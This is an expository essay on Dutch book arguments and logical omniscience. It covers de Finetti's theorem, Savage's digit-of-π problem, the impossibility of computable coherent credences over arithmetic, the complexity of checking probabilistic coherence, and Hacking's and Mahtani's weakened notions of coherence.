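# Logical omniscience in Dutch book arguments, and coherence for reasoners with limited computing power

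## What is a Dutch book, and why does avoiding one demand knowledge of all logic?

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as individually fair but that together lose them money however things turn out. The Dutch book argument is now the most famous defence of probabilism, the Bayesian view that a rational person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, mentioned the idea in passing in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the central theorem in 1931. The argument also implies that a rational person is certain of every truth of logic, including truths that nobody has worked out. This is called logical omniscience, and few people would accept it on its own.

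Nobody is sure where the term "Dutch book" comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek mentions a story about canny seventeenth-century Dutch merchants but thinks it speculative. He finds the phrase in print by 1955.

### Beliefs as prices

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and Dutch book arguments give it meaning by tying it to a price. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for mathematics undergraduates*, describes a lottery manager whose tickets each pay one euro if Spain wins the next football World Cup. The manager must set a single price and be willing to both buy and sell tickets at it. If the price were 1.20 euros, anyone could sell the manager tickets and keep at least 20 cents on each, whether or not Spain won. If it were negative, the manager would lose money by paying people to take tickets. Between 0 and 1, the price expresses how likely the manager thinks a Spanish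 win is. Similarly, someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow treats 70 cents as the fair price for buying or selling a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

The person whose credences are under examination posts the prices. The bookmaker then chooses which tickets to trade, how many, and in which direction. (At a racetrack it is the bookmaker who posts the odds, so the usual roles are reversed.)

For sentences, the probability axioms are these:

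1. No credence is negative: P(X) ≥ 0.
2. Every tautology has credence 1. A tautology is a sentence that comes out true however one assigns truth and falsehood to its parts, such as "it will rain or it will not".
3. If X and Y cannot both be true, then P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

If someone's prices break any of these rules, a bookmaker can guarantee them a loss. Suppose someone prices tickets on two incompatible sentences at 30 cents each, but prices a ticket on "one or the other" at 70 cents. The bookmaker buys the two separate tickets from them for 60 cents and sells them the combined one for 70. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses 10 cents.

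The second axiom is hard to satisfy when a person does not recognize a tautology. The formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if … then", is a tautology known as Peirce's Law, though hardly anyone sees at a glance that it is one. A person with credence 0.9 in it will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the formula is true. Because the formula is true whatever p and q stand for, the person is certain to pay out $1 and lose 10 cents on each ticket, or $100 on a thousand tickets.

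Suppose a person has credence 0.6 in A but only 0.5 in "A or B". The bookmaker sells them a ticket on A for 60 cents and buys a ticket on "A or B" from them for 50 cents.

| | Ticket on A, bought at 0.60 | Ticket on "A or B", sold at 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true or false | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| A false, B true | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| A false, B false | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

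Few people would post such prices with the two sentences side by side, but they might easily do so if the second were a long formula equivalent to "A or B".

A loss like this shows irrationality only with further premises, and Hájek discusses the problems with each. One premise is that a person's credences match their betting prices, but someone who needs a dollar for the bus home may sensibly gamble at poor odds to get it. Another is that a package of bets is worth the sum of the values of its bets. A person can also always decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that both Ramsey and de Finetti took incoherence, meaning openness to a Dutch book, to be a kind of inconsistency. On that reading, the lost money is a symptom of a fault in the person's opinions, which exists even if no bookmaker offers the bets.

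### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti's theorem identifies exactly which credences are open to a book. Fix a finite list of sentences and a set W of worlds, where a world, for this purpose, is just a way of marking each sentence on the list true (1) or false (0). Credences escape a Dutch book over W exactly when they are a weighted average of the truth-value assignments in W. In symbols, there must be weights λ, none negative and together summing to 1, such that for every sentence X on the list

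c(X) = Σ λ(w) · w(X), summing over the worlds w in W.

The same weights must apply to all the sentences at once. Pettigrew (2020) states the theorem in this form in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* and leaves W unspecified.

One half of the proof shows that there is no book if c is a weighted average of the worlds. Let S(X) be the number of tickets on X that the person buys, counting sales as negative. In world w, the person's total gain is the sum of S(X) · (w(X) − c(X)) over all sentences X. If c is a weighted average of the worlds, then averaging these gains with the same weights gives zero, so the person cannot lose in every world.

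*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) uses geometry for the other half. With n sentences, each world is a point in n-dimensional space, and so is the person's set of credences. The weighted averages of the worlds form a shape called the convex hull, with worlds at its corners. If the credences c lie outside this shape, let c* be the nearest point in it, and let the person's holdings be c − c*. In every world the person then loses at least the squared distance between c and c*.

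This recipe produces the Dutch book in the table. The person's credences in A and "A or B" are the point (0.6, 0.5). The logically possible worlds are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). They form a triangle, whose nearest point to the credences is (0.55, 0.55). Subtracting this point from the credences gives (0.05, −0.05), which means the person buys tickets on A and sells the same number on "A or B". Multiplying these holdings by twenty gives the trades above.

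*Betting on Quantum Objects* (2017) reports that Kühr and Mundici proved a version for infinite collections in 2007, which applies to sets of assignments that contain all their own limits. In this version, the credences may be either a weighted average of assignments or a limit of such averages.

The finite proof doesn't require the worlds in W to obey logic, so logic enters the argument only through the choice of worlds. If W also contained a world where A is true and "A or B" is false, the person in the table would collect $1 on the first ticket in that world, owe nothing on the second, and finish 90 cents ahead. The two trades would then no longer be a Dutch book over W.

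### Where omniscience comes from

W is usually the set of logically possible worlds, the assignments that break no law of logic. The weighted averages are then exactly the credences that obey the probability axioms. *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that credences obeying the axioms are weighted averages by setting each world's weight to the probability of the complete description that is true only at that world. With this W, de Finetti's theorem implies probabilism, including two demands about logic.

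The first is certainty in every logical truth. If T is true at every world in W, then w(T) is 1 for every w in W, and any weighted average of these values is also 1.

Second, if X entails Y, the person must be at least as confident in Y as in X. No world in W makes X true and Y false, so w(X) is never larger than w(Y), and the averages keep the same order. Logically equivalent sentences entail each other, so they must get equal credence, however different they look.

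It is possible to meet either demand while failing the other. Someone could be certain of every tautology and still hold 0.6 in A and 0.5 in "A or B". Someone else could give credence 0.9 to every sentence whatever. That person never loses confidence in passing from a premise to its consequence, but falls short of certainty in all the logical truths. (The credences are hopeless in other ways too, since they give 0.9 to contradictions.)

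The demand about entailment is the harder of the two to meet for anyone who works with theories. A mathematician who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem that follows from them, and one who is 95% confident in the axioms must be at least 95% confident in each theorem, even if its shortest proof would fill a library.

How much counts as logic also depends on W. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three versions of the second axiom, which require certainty in tautologies, in logical truths, or in all necessary truths. Under the weakest version, a person may still doubt that if b has a property, then something has it. This isn't a tautology, because its truth depends on the meaning of "something", but anyone who bets against it is sure to lose. The strongest version also requires certainty that nothing is both red and green all over, and on some readings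 it requires certainty about identities too. *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* gives the example of George Orwell, who was Eric Blair in every metaphysically possible world in which he existed. If W is the set of metaphysically possible worlds, a reader who has never heard that Orwell was a pen name is open to a Dutch book. The middle version covers a great deal of mathematics, since theorems follow from axioms by the logic of "every" and "some" together with "and", "or" and "not". Even this version can't be met by a routine method, because no general procedure can decide which sentences are logical truths.

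Hájek accepts that the argument's standard of rationality is not a human one. He writes that it is an ideal suited to logically omniscient agents, and that the "you" in the argument is one of them. This position is consistent, but it gives people who do not know all of logic little advice about what their credences should be.

### Savage's digit of π

The statistician Leonard J. Savage, whose theory of personal probability did much to spread the Bayesian approach, raised the problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if doing so cost more than the prize was worth.

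The decimal digit of π in place 10^100 is far beyond any that has been computed, so a sensible person might give credence 0.1 to each of the ten possibilities. These credences add up to 1, and they favor no digit without a reason. But a short list of axioms for arithmetic settles which digit it is, so someone who is certain of the axioms must put credence 1 on the right digit and 0 on the other nine. Suppose the digit is 4. A bookmaker who knows this can buy the ticket on 4 from the person for 10 cents and collect $1, leaving the person 90 cents poorer.

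The standard argument treats a bookmaker who knows the digit of π differently from one with inside information about a horse race, and Hájek's account of what a bookmaker may know shows why. A bookmaker who knows which horse will win can take the person's money in the actual circumstances, but in other possible circumstances another horse wins and the same bet pays the person. Once the axioms are fixed, the digit of π is the same in every logically possible world, so the person loses in all of them.

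Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would "entail paradox". He was inclined to believe that it would, but said he could not demonstrate it. A paradox might arise because deciding whether to compute the digit means comparing the cost with the expected benefit of finding out. A coherent person already has credence 1 in the right digit, so the computation never has any value. To give it a value, the theory would have to permit uncertainty about the digit, which it forbids. Making the comparison also takes thought, which has its own cost. In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a solution, which was to widen the set of worlds to include those a person has not yet ruled out.

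The digit of π can at least be calculated by a known method. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked answers can also be solved easily, was still open in early December 2026, and no routine calculation will settle it. If the axioms of mathematics imply an answer, a person who is certain of those axioms must also be certain of that answer to avoid a Dutch book.

### Coin tosses and truth tables

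Although the demand is extreme, it did not trouble Bayesians at first. Pettigrew attributes this to the problems on which they first used the theory. Suppose someone wants to decide between two hypotheses about the chance that a coin lands heads, and will see it tossed twenty times. There are few hypotheses and a fixed list of possible results, and anyone who understands the set-up can see how they all bear on one another. Omniscience here requires certainty that if the first toss was not heads it was tails, and at least as much confidence in heads on the first toss as in heads on the first two. A person who failed at either would seem confused. The requirement is harmless here because the person already knows, or can see almost at once, all the logic the problem involves.

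Pettigrew's other case is a first-year student who has just learned the method of truth tables and has to find out whether Peirce's Law is a tautology. The student knows that "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and works down the rows:

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
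| F | F | T | F | T |

Before filling in the first row, the student might reasonably have credence 0.5 in the formula. After two rows that end in T, 0.8 seems reasonable, and the student's confidence should keep rising until the last row settles the matter. Pettigrew thinks this is plainly not irrational, and it is hard to disagree, because the student understands the formula and is checking it by a sound method. But if we judge coherence over the logically possible worlds, a student with credence 0.8 is open to a sure loss of 20 cents on every dollar staked. All four rows were in W from the beginning, so the only coherent credence was 1, even before the student began the table.

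Avoiding a sure loss can require a blind guess instead of a credence that fits the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who must set a betting price for a sentence that she knows is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. If she chooses any price strictly between 0 and 1, a bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money. If she picks 0 or 1 blindly, she may be right and avoid the loss. Yet if she has no idea which is right, a credence of 0.5 seems more reasonable than full confidence either way, because it reflects her evidence.

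## Can any computable reasoner be fully coherent?

A computer program can have fully coherent credences, but only if it is certain of something that logic leaves open. It can't be both coherent and certain of ordinary arithmetic. The usual slogan, that no computable reasoner can be coherent, is therefore too strong. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) write in *Inductive Coherence* that "no computable distribution can achieve coherence", but they mean coherence relative to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A forum post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, wrongly makes the same claim about first-order logic itself, the logic of "every" and "some".

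A reasoner's credences are computable if a single program, given any sentence and any margin of error, eventually prints a fraction within that margin of the reasoner's credence in the sentence.

### The dogmatic exception

Suppose a universe contains only one object, and the object's properties are specified. "Everything is red" and "something is red" are then both true exactly when that object is red. A program can work out whether any first-order sentence is true in this universe by checking the one object. If the program gives credence 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the rest, its credences are a weighted average of logically possible worlds, with all the weight on one world. By de Finetti's theorem, these credences are not open to a Dutch book.

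A reasoner with these credences is certain that only one thing exists. The numerals 0 and 1 must both name that thing, so the reasoner is also certain that 0 = 1. Evidence can't change these credences, because they are all 0 or 1. A Bayesian who learns B changes their credence in A to P(A and B)/P(B). If P(B) is 1, the credence in A stays the same, and if P(B) is 0, the formula is undefined. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) makes the same point about any credences that are all 0 or 1.

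A less dogmatic reasoner can list all the finite universes in order of size and give the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Its credence in a sentence is the total weight of the universes where the sentence is true. To calculate this credence to within 1/1,000, it needs to check only the first ten universes, because the rest together weigh less than that. If it learns that there are at least three things, it drops the universes with one or two. But the reasoner is certain that the number of things is finite, and arithmetic needs infinitely many numbers. It therefore gives credence 0 to two of the simplest axioms of arithmetic taken together: that 0 is not the successor of any number, and that different numbers have different successors.

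### Why no program can be coherent and certain of arithmetic

A reasoner is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic if it gives credence 1 to every theorem and, whenever the axioms prove that two sentences can't both be true, its credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of its credences in each. Such a reasoner knows the output of every computation that stops, because a record of the steps amounts to a proof of the result.

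Mercier and colleagues use a coherent reasoner's credences to build a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. This is a set of sentences that includes every theorem, includes either the sentence or its negation for each sentence of arithmetic, and implies no contradiction. No program can decide which sentences are theorems, but this alone doesn't show that the credences are uncomputable, because a coherent reasoner may also be certain of sentences that are not theorems, so a list of its certainties would not pick out the theorems.

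Suppose some program computes coherent credences P that assign probability 1 to every axiom of Peano arithmetic. A program can then confirm that a credence is above 0 by computing it to within 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, stopping once the estimate is larger than the margin of error. The test runs forever if the credence is exactly 0.

Now take all the sentences of arithmetic in order. Let K be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, starting with a tautology, which has credence 1. For the next sentence X, coherence requires that

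P(K and X) + P(K and not X) = P(K).

Since P(K) is above 0, at least one of the two terms on the left is too. The program alternates between testing each one, and accepts X or "not X" depending on which test stops first. The new K also has positive credence, so the program moves on to the next sentence.

Every step ends, because at least one test must stop, so for each sentence in the language the program eventually accepts either it or its negation. The accepted sentences are consistent, because any contradiction would follow from finitely many of them, and the conjunction of those would have credence 0. They also include every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has credence 0 and the program can never accept it.

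The program has therefore produced a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, which is impossible. By the first incompleteness theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Kurt Gödel's original proof assumed something stronger than consistency, and the sentences accepted above may not meet that assumption because they may include falsehoods about numbers. The argument therefore needs J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement, which assumes only consistency.

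It doesn't help much to require only that a program approach each credence from below, reporting lower bounds such as "at least 0.3" but no upper bounds. Running the program on "not X" would give upper bounds on P(X), because P(not X) = 1 − P(X), so the credences would still be computable.

A program can, however, produce estimates that eventually converge to coherent credences, if we don't require a bound on their error at any given time. Mercier and colleagues construct such credences, some of which allow learning from evidence, but consider them useless for finite beings because nothing guarantees how fast the errors shrink. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, which are computable reasoners that approach coherence and satisfy further conditions along the way.

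In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir studied a stronger requirement, that credences give 1 to every truth about the whole numbers, whether or not the axioms prove it. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can even define such credences. A formula that did would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

### Open-mindedness and Church's theorem

Someone might prefer to be certain only of logical truths, and to give some credence to everything else that could be true. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) shows why this is attractive. Suppose a person initially treats each raven's color as the toss of a fair coin. The credence that the first m ravens are all black is then (1/2)^m, so the credence that all of infinitely many ravens are black must be 0, and it stays 0 however many black ravens the person sees.

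But no program can be this open-minded and coherent. A sentence is satisfiable if it is true in at least one possible universe. Suppose a program computes coherent credences that are positive for every satisfiable first-order sentence. To find out whether X is satisfiable, run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of "not X". If X is unsatisfiable, "not X" is a logical truth, and every first-order logical truth has a proof, so this search will succeed.
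2. Test whether X has positive credence. If X is satisfiable, this test will stop.

Neither search can give a wrong answer, because a coherent reasoner must assign credence 0 to any unsatisfiable sentence. Together they would decide which sentences are logical truths, because X is a logical truth exactly when "not X" is unsatisfiable. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every sentence of first-order logic.

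So every computable coherent reasoner is certain that some satisfiable sentence is false. For example, the reasoner that spreads credence over finite universes rules out infinite ones. The 2012 paper sketches an agent with a slightly weaker form of open-mindedness, and calls the agent "fictitious" because many of its operations are incomputable.

### When there are only finitely many worlds

These obstacles disappear if the reasoner considers only formulas built from a fixed, finite set of atomic sentences using "and", "or" and "not". A program can give equal weight to every row of the truth table and set its credence in a formula to the share of rows in which the formula is true. These credences are coherent, and they are positive for every formula that could be true.

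Computing these open-minded credences can take a long time. A reasoner who could quickly state them exactly could also quickly tell whether any formula is satisfiable, by checking whether its credence is above 0. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for solving every case would give fast methods for all other problems with easily checked solutions. Fast open-minded coherence would therefore imply that P = NP. A dogmatic reasoner could still be both coherent and fast, by choosing one row of the truth table and fully believing whatever is true in it.

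A more modest task is to check whether someone's credences in a short list of sentences are coherent. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) begins with an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in which a person has credence 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "if A then B". These credences are coherent if and only if the four possible worlds can be given weights that produce them.

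| A | B | If A then B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | p |
| T | F | F | q |
| F | T | T | r |
| F | F | T | s |

None of the weights may be negative, and they must satisfy four equations:

- p + q + r + s = 1
- p + q = 0.8 (the credence in A)
- p + r = 0.3 (the credence in B)
- p + r + s = 0.6 (the credence in "if A then B")

A set of linear equations and inequalities like this is a linear program. Subtracting the last equation from the first gives q = 0.4, and the second then gives p = 0.4. But the third requires r = −0.1, which is not allowed, so the credences are incoherent.

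A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the person tickets on A and "if A then B" for a total of $1.40 and buying a ticket on B from them for 30 cents. The person has paid a net $1.10 but can get back at most $1, because if both of their tickets pay, B is true and they owe $1 on the ticket they sold. Raising the credence in B to 0.4 makes the credences coherent, with weights p = 0.4, q = 0.4, r = 0 and s = 0.2.

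Each additional atomic sentence doubles the number of worlds, since it can be true or false in each of the old worlds. Three atomic sentences give 8 worlds, ten give 1,024, and a hundred give about 10^30. The linear program has one unknown weight for each world.

Confirming that credences are coherent is still easy once someone has found the right weights. As Georgakopoulos and colleagues point out, if m credences are coherent, some set of at most m + 1 worlds is enough to produce them. Finding those worlds is hard. If all the credences are 1, they are coherent exactly when the sentences can all be true together, so checking coherence is at least as hard as satisfiability. The problem is therefore NP-complete. It is also NP-complete for some richer logics of probability, according to *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017).

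Probabilities can make an easy logical problem hard. Satisfiability is easy if every sentence is an "or" of at most two parts, each an atomic sentence or its negation, but Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that checking whether credences in such sentences are coherent is NP-complete. Their proof uses the problem of coloring a network of points with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. Suppose someone has credence 1/3 in each color for each point, and is certain that no point has two colors and that no joined points match. The three credences for a point add up to 1, so in any world with positive weight, every point has exactly one color and the network is correctly colored. Conversely, if there is a correct coloring, rotating its colors gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three yields the stated credences. The credences are therefore coherent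 exactly when the network can be correctly colored, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

Not every case is hard. Finger and De Bona, in a later paper also called *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, describe three friends who each claim to visit a bar on only 60% of nights, although at least two of them are there every night. There are eight worlds, but nobody needs to list them to see the inconsistency, because the claims imply an average of 1.8 friends a night, which is less than two. Finger and De Bona also report that by the early 1990s programs had solved problems with 140 atomic sentences, and so about 10^42 worlds, by generating worlds only as needed.

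To confirm that a package of bets is a Dutch book, the bookmaker must find the world in which the person does best and check that the person loses even there. This is a version of MAXSAT, the problem of choosing a world that makes the greatest total weight of sentences true, and it is also NP-complete.

### What can we demand of a reasoner?

In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild argues from such impossibility results that a norm no computable agent can satisfy is not a norm for real agents. On this view, real agents have no duty to be coherent, though it doesn't follow that they ought to be incoherent. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whose work Lopez-Wild discusses, defends ideal epistemology, which asks what a believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Carr holds that "ought" does not imply "can" in that inquiry. Such an ideal can still be useful for measuring how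 far a real person falls short.

Even if we accept Lopez-Wild's principle, it doesn't show that a mathematician is free to doubt any particular theorem, because the theorems about arithmetic concern credences in every sentence of a language at once. For any finite list of sentences, there is a program that has coherent credences and is certain of every theorem on the list, because it can store the right answers in a table. However, the mathematician may not know which table is the right one.

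The principle also doesn't excuse incoherence in the propositional case. Lopez-Wild deliberately ignores limits on time and memory, and a program with enough of both can check any finite set of credences. But 300 atomic sentences give about 10^90 worlds, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it seems unreasonable to blame a person for missing an inconsistency that only a full search would reveal. A standard that excuses such a person has to depend on how much work a computation takes. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom Lopez-Wild discusses, defends a standard like this. He argues that what is rational for an agent depends on its abilities and the resources needed to use them. It would still be fair to expect someone who sees A, B and "if A then B" side by side to notice that credences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, respectively, are incoherent.

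## Does a sure loss count if neither bettor can see it?

Ian Hacking thought that a sure loss neither bettor could foresee did not show irrationality. In his 1967 reply to Savage, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, he kept the link between credences and betting but changed what counts as a bet and which possibilities a person has to guard against.

Hacking began by pointing out that Savage's digit of π is only one way of being ignorant of logic. There are three:

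1. There is a known method for finding the answer, but it costs too much to use. This is the position of someone betting on a remote digit of π.
2. There is no known method. Perhaps nobody has one, or perhaps others do but the person who has to decide does not. A student facing Peirce's Law a week before the lecture on truth tables is in this position.
3. There is no possible method. By Church's theorem, no procedure can tell for every pair of first-order sentences whether one follows from the other.

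Savage had asked about making an allowance for the effort of thinking. That would help with the first kind of ignorance, but not when a person has no method, because there is then no calculation whose effort could be counted.

### Bets that wait for an answer

In the standard argument, a ticket on a sentence pays if the sentence is true, even if nobody ever learns that it is. Hacking's revised bet pays only if the parties find out the answer. Its price presumably expresses the buyer's credence only if the buyer gets a refund when they never find out. Otherwise a ticket on a digit of π that nobody will ever compute would be worthless, however confident the buyer was about the digit.

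The usual Dutch book theorem fails for bets that pay only if someone verifies the formula, because the loss is no longer certain even when the formula is a tautology. A student with credence 0.8 in Peirce's Law will sell a $1 ticket on it for 80 cents, and loses 20 cents if someone finishes the truth table. If nobody does, the student loses nothing.

An incoherent person can even profit from incomplete discoveries. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in a long formula that is equivalent to "A or B", though neither they nor the bookmaker has noticed the equivalence. As before, the bookmaker sells them a ticket on A and buys one from them on the formula.

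| What the parties find out | Ticket on A, bought at 0.60 | Ticket on the formula, sold at 0.50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are true | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| A is true, nothing about the formula | +0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| The formula is false, nothing about A | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula is true whenever A is, but someone who learns A may not learn the formula. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit depended on both bets paying out together.

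### What a person has not ruled out

Hacking calls something personally possible for someone if they do not know it is false. He uses "know" in the strict sense an examiner does, giving marks for the answers a candidate has reached, not for everything that follows from them. In this sense a person may know p, know that if p then q, and know that the inference from these to q is valid, but still not know q because they have never put the two premises together.

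With this notion Hacking weakens the two axioms that mention logic:

1. If you know X, your credence in X is 1.
2. If you know that X and Y are not both true, P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

The standard axioms apply to every tautology and every incompatible pair, whether or not you have recognized them.

The weaker axioms still require your credences to respect any entailment you know about, provided you know a little elementary logic. Suppose you know that X entails Y. Then you know that X and "not Y" are not both true, so P(X or not Y) = P(X) + P(not Y). If you also know that exactly one of Y and "not Y" is true, then P(not Y) = 1 − P(Y), so P(X or not Y) = P(X) + 1 − P(Y). No credence is above 1, so P(X) is at most P(Y). For example, someone who knows that A entails "A or B" can't have credence 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The axioms do allow those credences if the second sentence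 is instead a long formula that the person doesn't recognize as a consequence of the first.

Hacking then replaces the Dutch book theorem with a weaker one. If your credences meet his conditions, someone who knows no more than you cannot bet with you knowing that they will win.

De Finetti's theorem offers a simple way to see why. Let W be the truth-value assignments you have not ruled out, and suppose your credences are a weighted average of them. No package of bets loses you money at every assignment in W, so there is at least one at which you do not lose. A bettor who knows no more than you has not ruled that one out either, and so can't know that they will win. (Pettigrew's formal version also uses worlds, but defines personal possibility without the concept of knowledge.)

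Someone who breaks the axioms has no such protection. Suppose a person knows that it will either rain or not, and not both, but has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. A bettor with no further information can sell them a $1 ticket on rain for $0.60 and a $1 ticket on no rain for $0.50. Exactly one ticket will pay once they see the weather, so the bettor knows in advance that the person will lose $0.10.

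### The double-headed coin

A better-informed bettor may still be certain of winning. In Hacking's example, you think a double-headed coin is ordinary and price a ticket on heads at 50 cents. Someone who has seen both sides buys as many tickets as you will sell, knowing that every one will pay. You will lose money, but your credences are coherent. Hacking thinks the person who has calculated the digit of π is in the same position as the person who has examined the coin, and that their certain profit shows that they know more than you.

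*Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) describes a similar case that doesn't involve logic. In the morning, a cricket fan has credence 1/2 that rain will stop the day's match. By lunchtime storm clouds have gathered, and the fan's credence has risen to 3/4. A bookmaker who knew in advance that this would happen could buy a ticket from the fan for 50p in the morning, sell an identical one back for 75p at lunchtime, and make 25p whatever happened to the match. If this showed incoherence, anyone who ever changed their mind would be incoherent.

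A defender of the standard argument will reply that the coin, the clouds and the horse race could have turned out differently, but the digit of π could not. This is correct, but the reply assumes that the logically possible worlds are the ones that matter, which Hacking denies.

Pettigrew argues for Hacking's side by starting with too few worlds and adding more. If only the actual world mattered, you would be irrational whenever another choice would have turned out better, which confuses the best choice with the rational one. If every metaphysically possible world were added, people who lack information would still count as irrational, like the reader who has never heard that Orwell was a pen name. Pettigrew thinks the logically possible worlds are too few for the same reason. You may not have reasoned long enough to rule out a world where the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only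 finitely many primes.

All three verdicts rest on a rough idea of rationality as doing the best you can with limited resources, judged from your own limited perspective. If that idea is right, the digit and the coin should be treated alike. But Hájek takes the Dutch book argument to concern logically omniscient agents, so he can accept everything Pettigrew says about limited people and deny that the argument is about them.

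### From "not known to be false" to "true"

Hacking's theory is the weakest of six he lists, which differ in what they count as possible. In his theory, a sentence is possible for you if you do not know it to be false. Under the strictest, a sentence is possible only if it is true, so a coherent person would be certain of every truth, including who will win the next World Cup.

A person may know p and "if p then q" without connecting them. Under the weakest theory on such a scale, "not q" is still possible for this person. A stricter theory could exclude whatever contradicts what they know, so they would have to be certain of q. Ordinary probabilism is stricter than Hacking's theory because it excludes everything that logic excludes, known or not, but it still leaves most questions of fact open.

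Hacking's list includes a proposal from Vickers (1965), in *Some Remarks on Coherence and Subjective Probability*. Vickers defended the idea that the probability calculus is a logic of partial belief. One advantage he saw was that it gives a clear meaning to the consistency of such beliefs. Hacking's list shows that this meaning also depends on which possibilities one chooses to consider.

Vickers returned to the subject in *Logic, Probability, and Coherence* (2001). He acknowledged that treating probability as strength of belief presumes logical omniscience, and he tried to state exactly how logic constrains probability. He used a minor theorem of de Finetti's, that the probabilities of a finite set of sentences add up to the expected number of true sentences among them. The total must therefore lie between the smallest and largest number of those sentences that could be true together.

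Suppose a person has credences of 0.8 in A, 0.3 in B, 0.6 in "if A then B" and 0.7 in "not B". The credences in A, "if A then B" and "not B" add up to 2.1. At most two of these three sentences can be true together, so coherent credences in them can add up to at most 2, and this person's credences are incoherent. But a person who has not noticed the conflict has not ruled out that all three are true, so for that person the limit is 3, and 2.1 is within it.

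### Does the theory excuse too much?

Hacking's theorem covers every bettor who knows no more than you, whether or not one ever turns up, so on his view your rationality doesn't depend on who happens to be betting with you. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, regards the cunning bettor as a dramatic device and places the fault in how a person values contracts. If you value each of two contracts at one ounce of gold, and a third contract pays exactly what the two would pay together, you should value the third at two ounces. What you know matters on this account too, because if you can't tell that the third contract pays the same as the other two together, giving it a different value isn't obviously wrong.

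In Hacking's sense, whether someone's credences are coherent depends partly on what that person knows. A student who gives Peirce's Law a credence of 0.8 after completing two of the four rows of its truth table is coherent, but she is incoherent if she still gives it 0.8 after completing all four. To check her coherence, an outsider would need to know what she has worked out as well as her credences.

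The more serious worry is that a person who never reasons faces too few constraints. Someone can give A, B and "if A then B" credences of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and remain coherent by not thinking about how the three are related. The less logic they know, the fewer constraints they face. A person who knew no logic at all could give credence 0.9 to every sentence and to its negation. Studying logic would make this person incoherent unless they changed their credences as they learned.

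Hacking can say that this person's fault is failing to think, since he also allows people to weigh the effort of a calculation against its likely benefit. This division of blame is reasonable. A careful mathematician who is unsure of a hard theorem and a lazy person who ignores an obvious inference may both be coherent, and only the second deserves criticism. But coherence is then a much smaller achievement than in the standard theory, and Hacking needs a separate account of when people ought to think harder.

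### Losing under every interpretation

Mahtani also thinks the standard argument implies that too many people are irrational, but focuses on people who don't fully know their own minds. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but only credence 0.8 that this is her credence. She will therefore accept 80p for a promise to pay £1 if her credence about London is 0.75. It is, so she loses 20p. A bookmaker who knew only her credences would know this in advance, so by the usual test she is incoherent. Yet it seems no more irrational to be slightly unsure of one's own credences than to be unsure of one's blood group.

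Mahtani's solution adapts a standard definition of logical consistency, on which a set of sentences is consistent if they are all true under some interpretation, meaning an assignment of meanings to the non-logical words. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is mistaken but consistent, because the words could have meant that all cats are mammals. If they also believe that there is a pencil that is not a fish, they are inconsistent, because no reading of "pencil" and "fish" makes both sentences true. By analogy, Mahtani proposes that a set of bets shows incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation of the sentences bet on. The bookmaker may therefore use the meanings of logical words such as "not" and "all" to guarantee a loss, but not the meaning of a word like "whale".

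A person with credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all are can still lose 10p for certain, whatever "whale" means. Charlotte's loss, however, depends on what "credence" means. If it meant half a person's actual credence, the sentence "Charlotte's credence is 0.75" would be false, because half of hers is 0.375, and she would keep the 80p.

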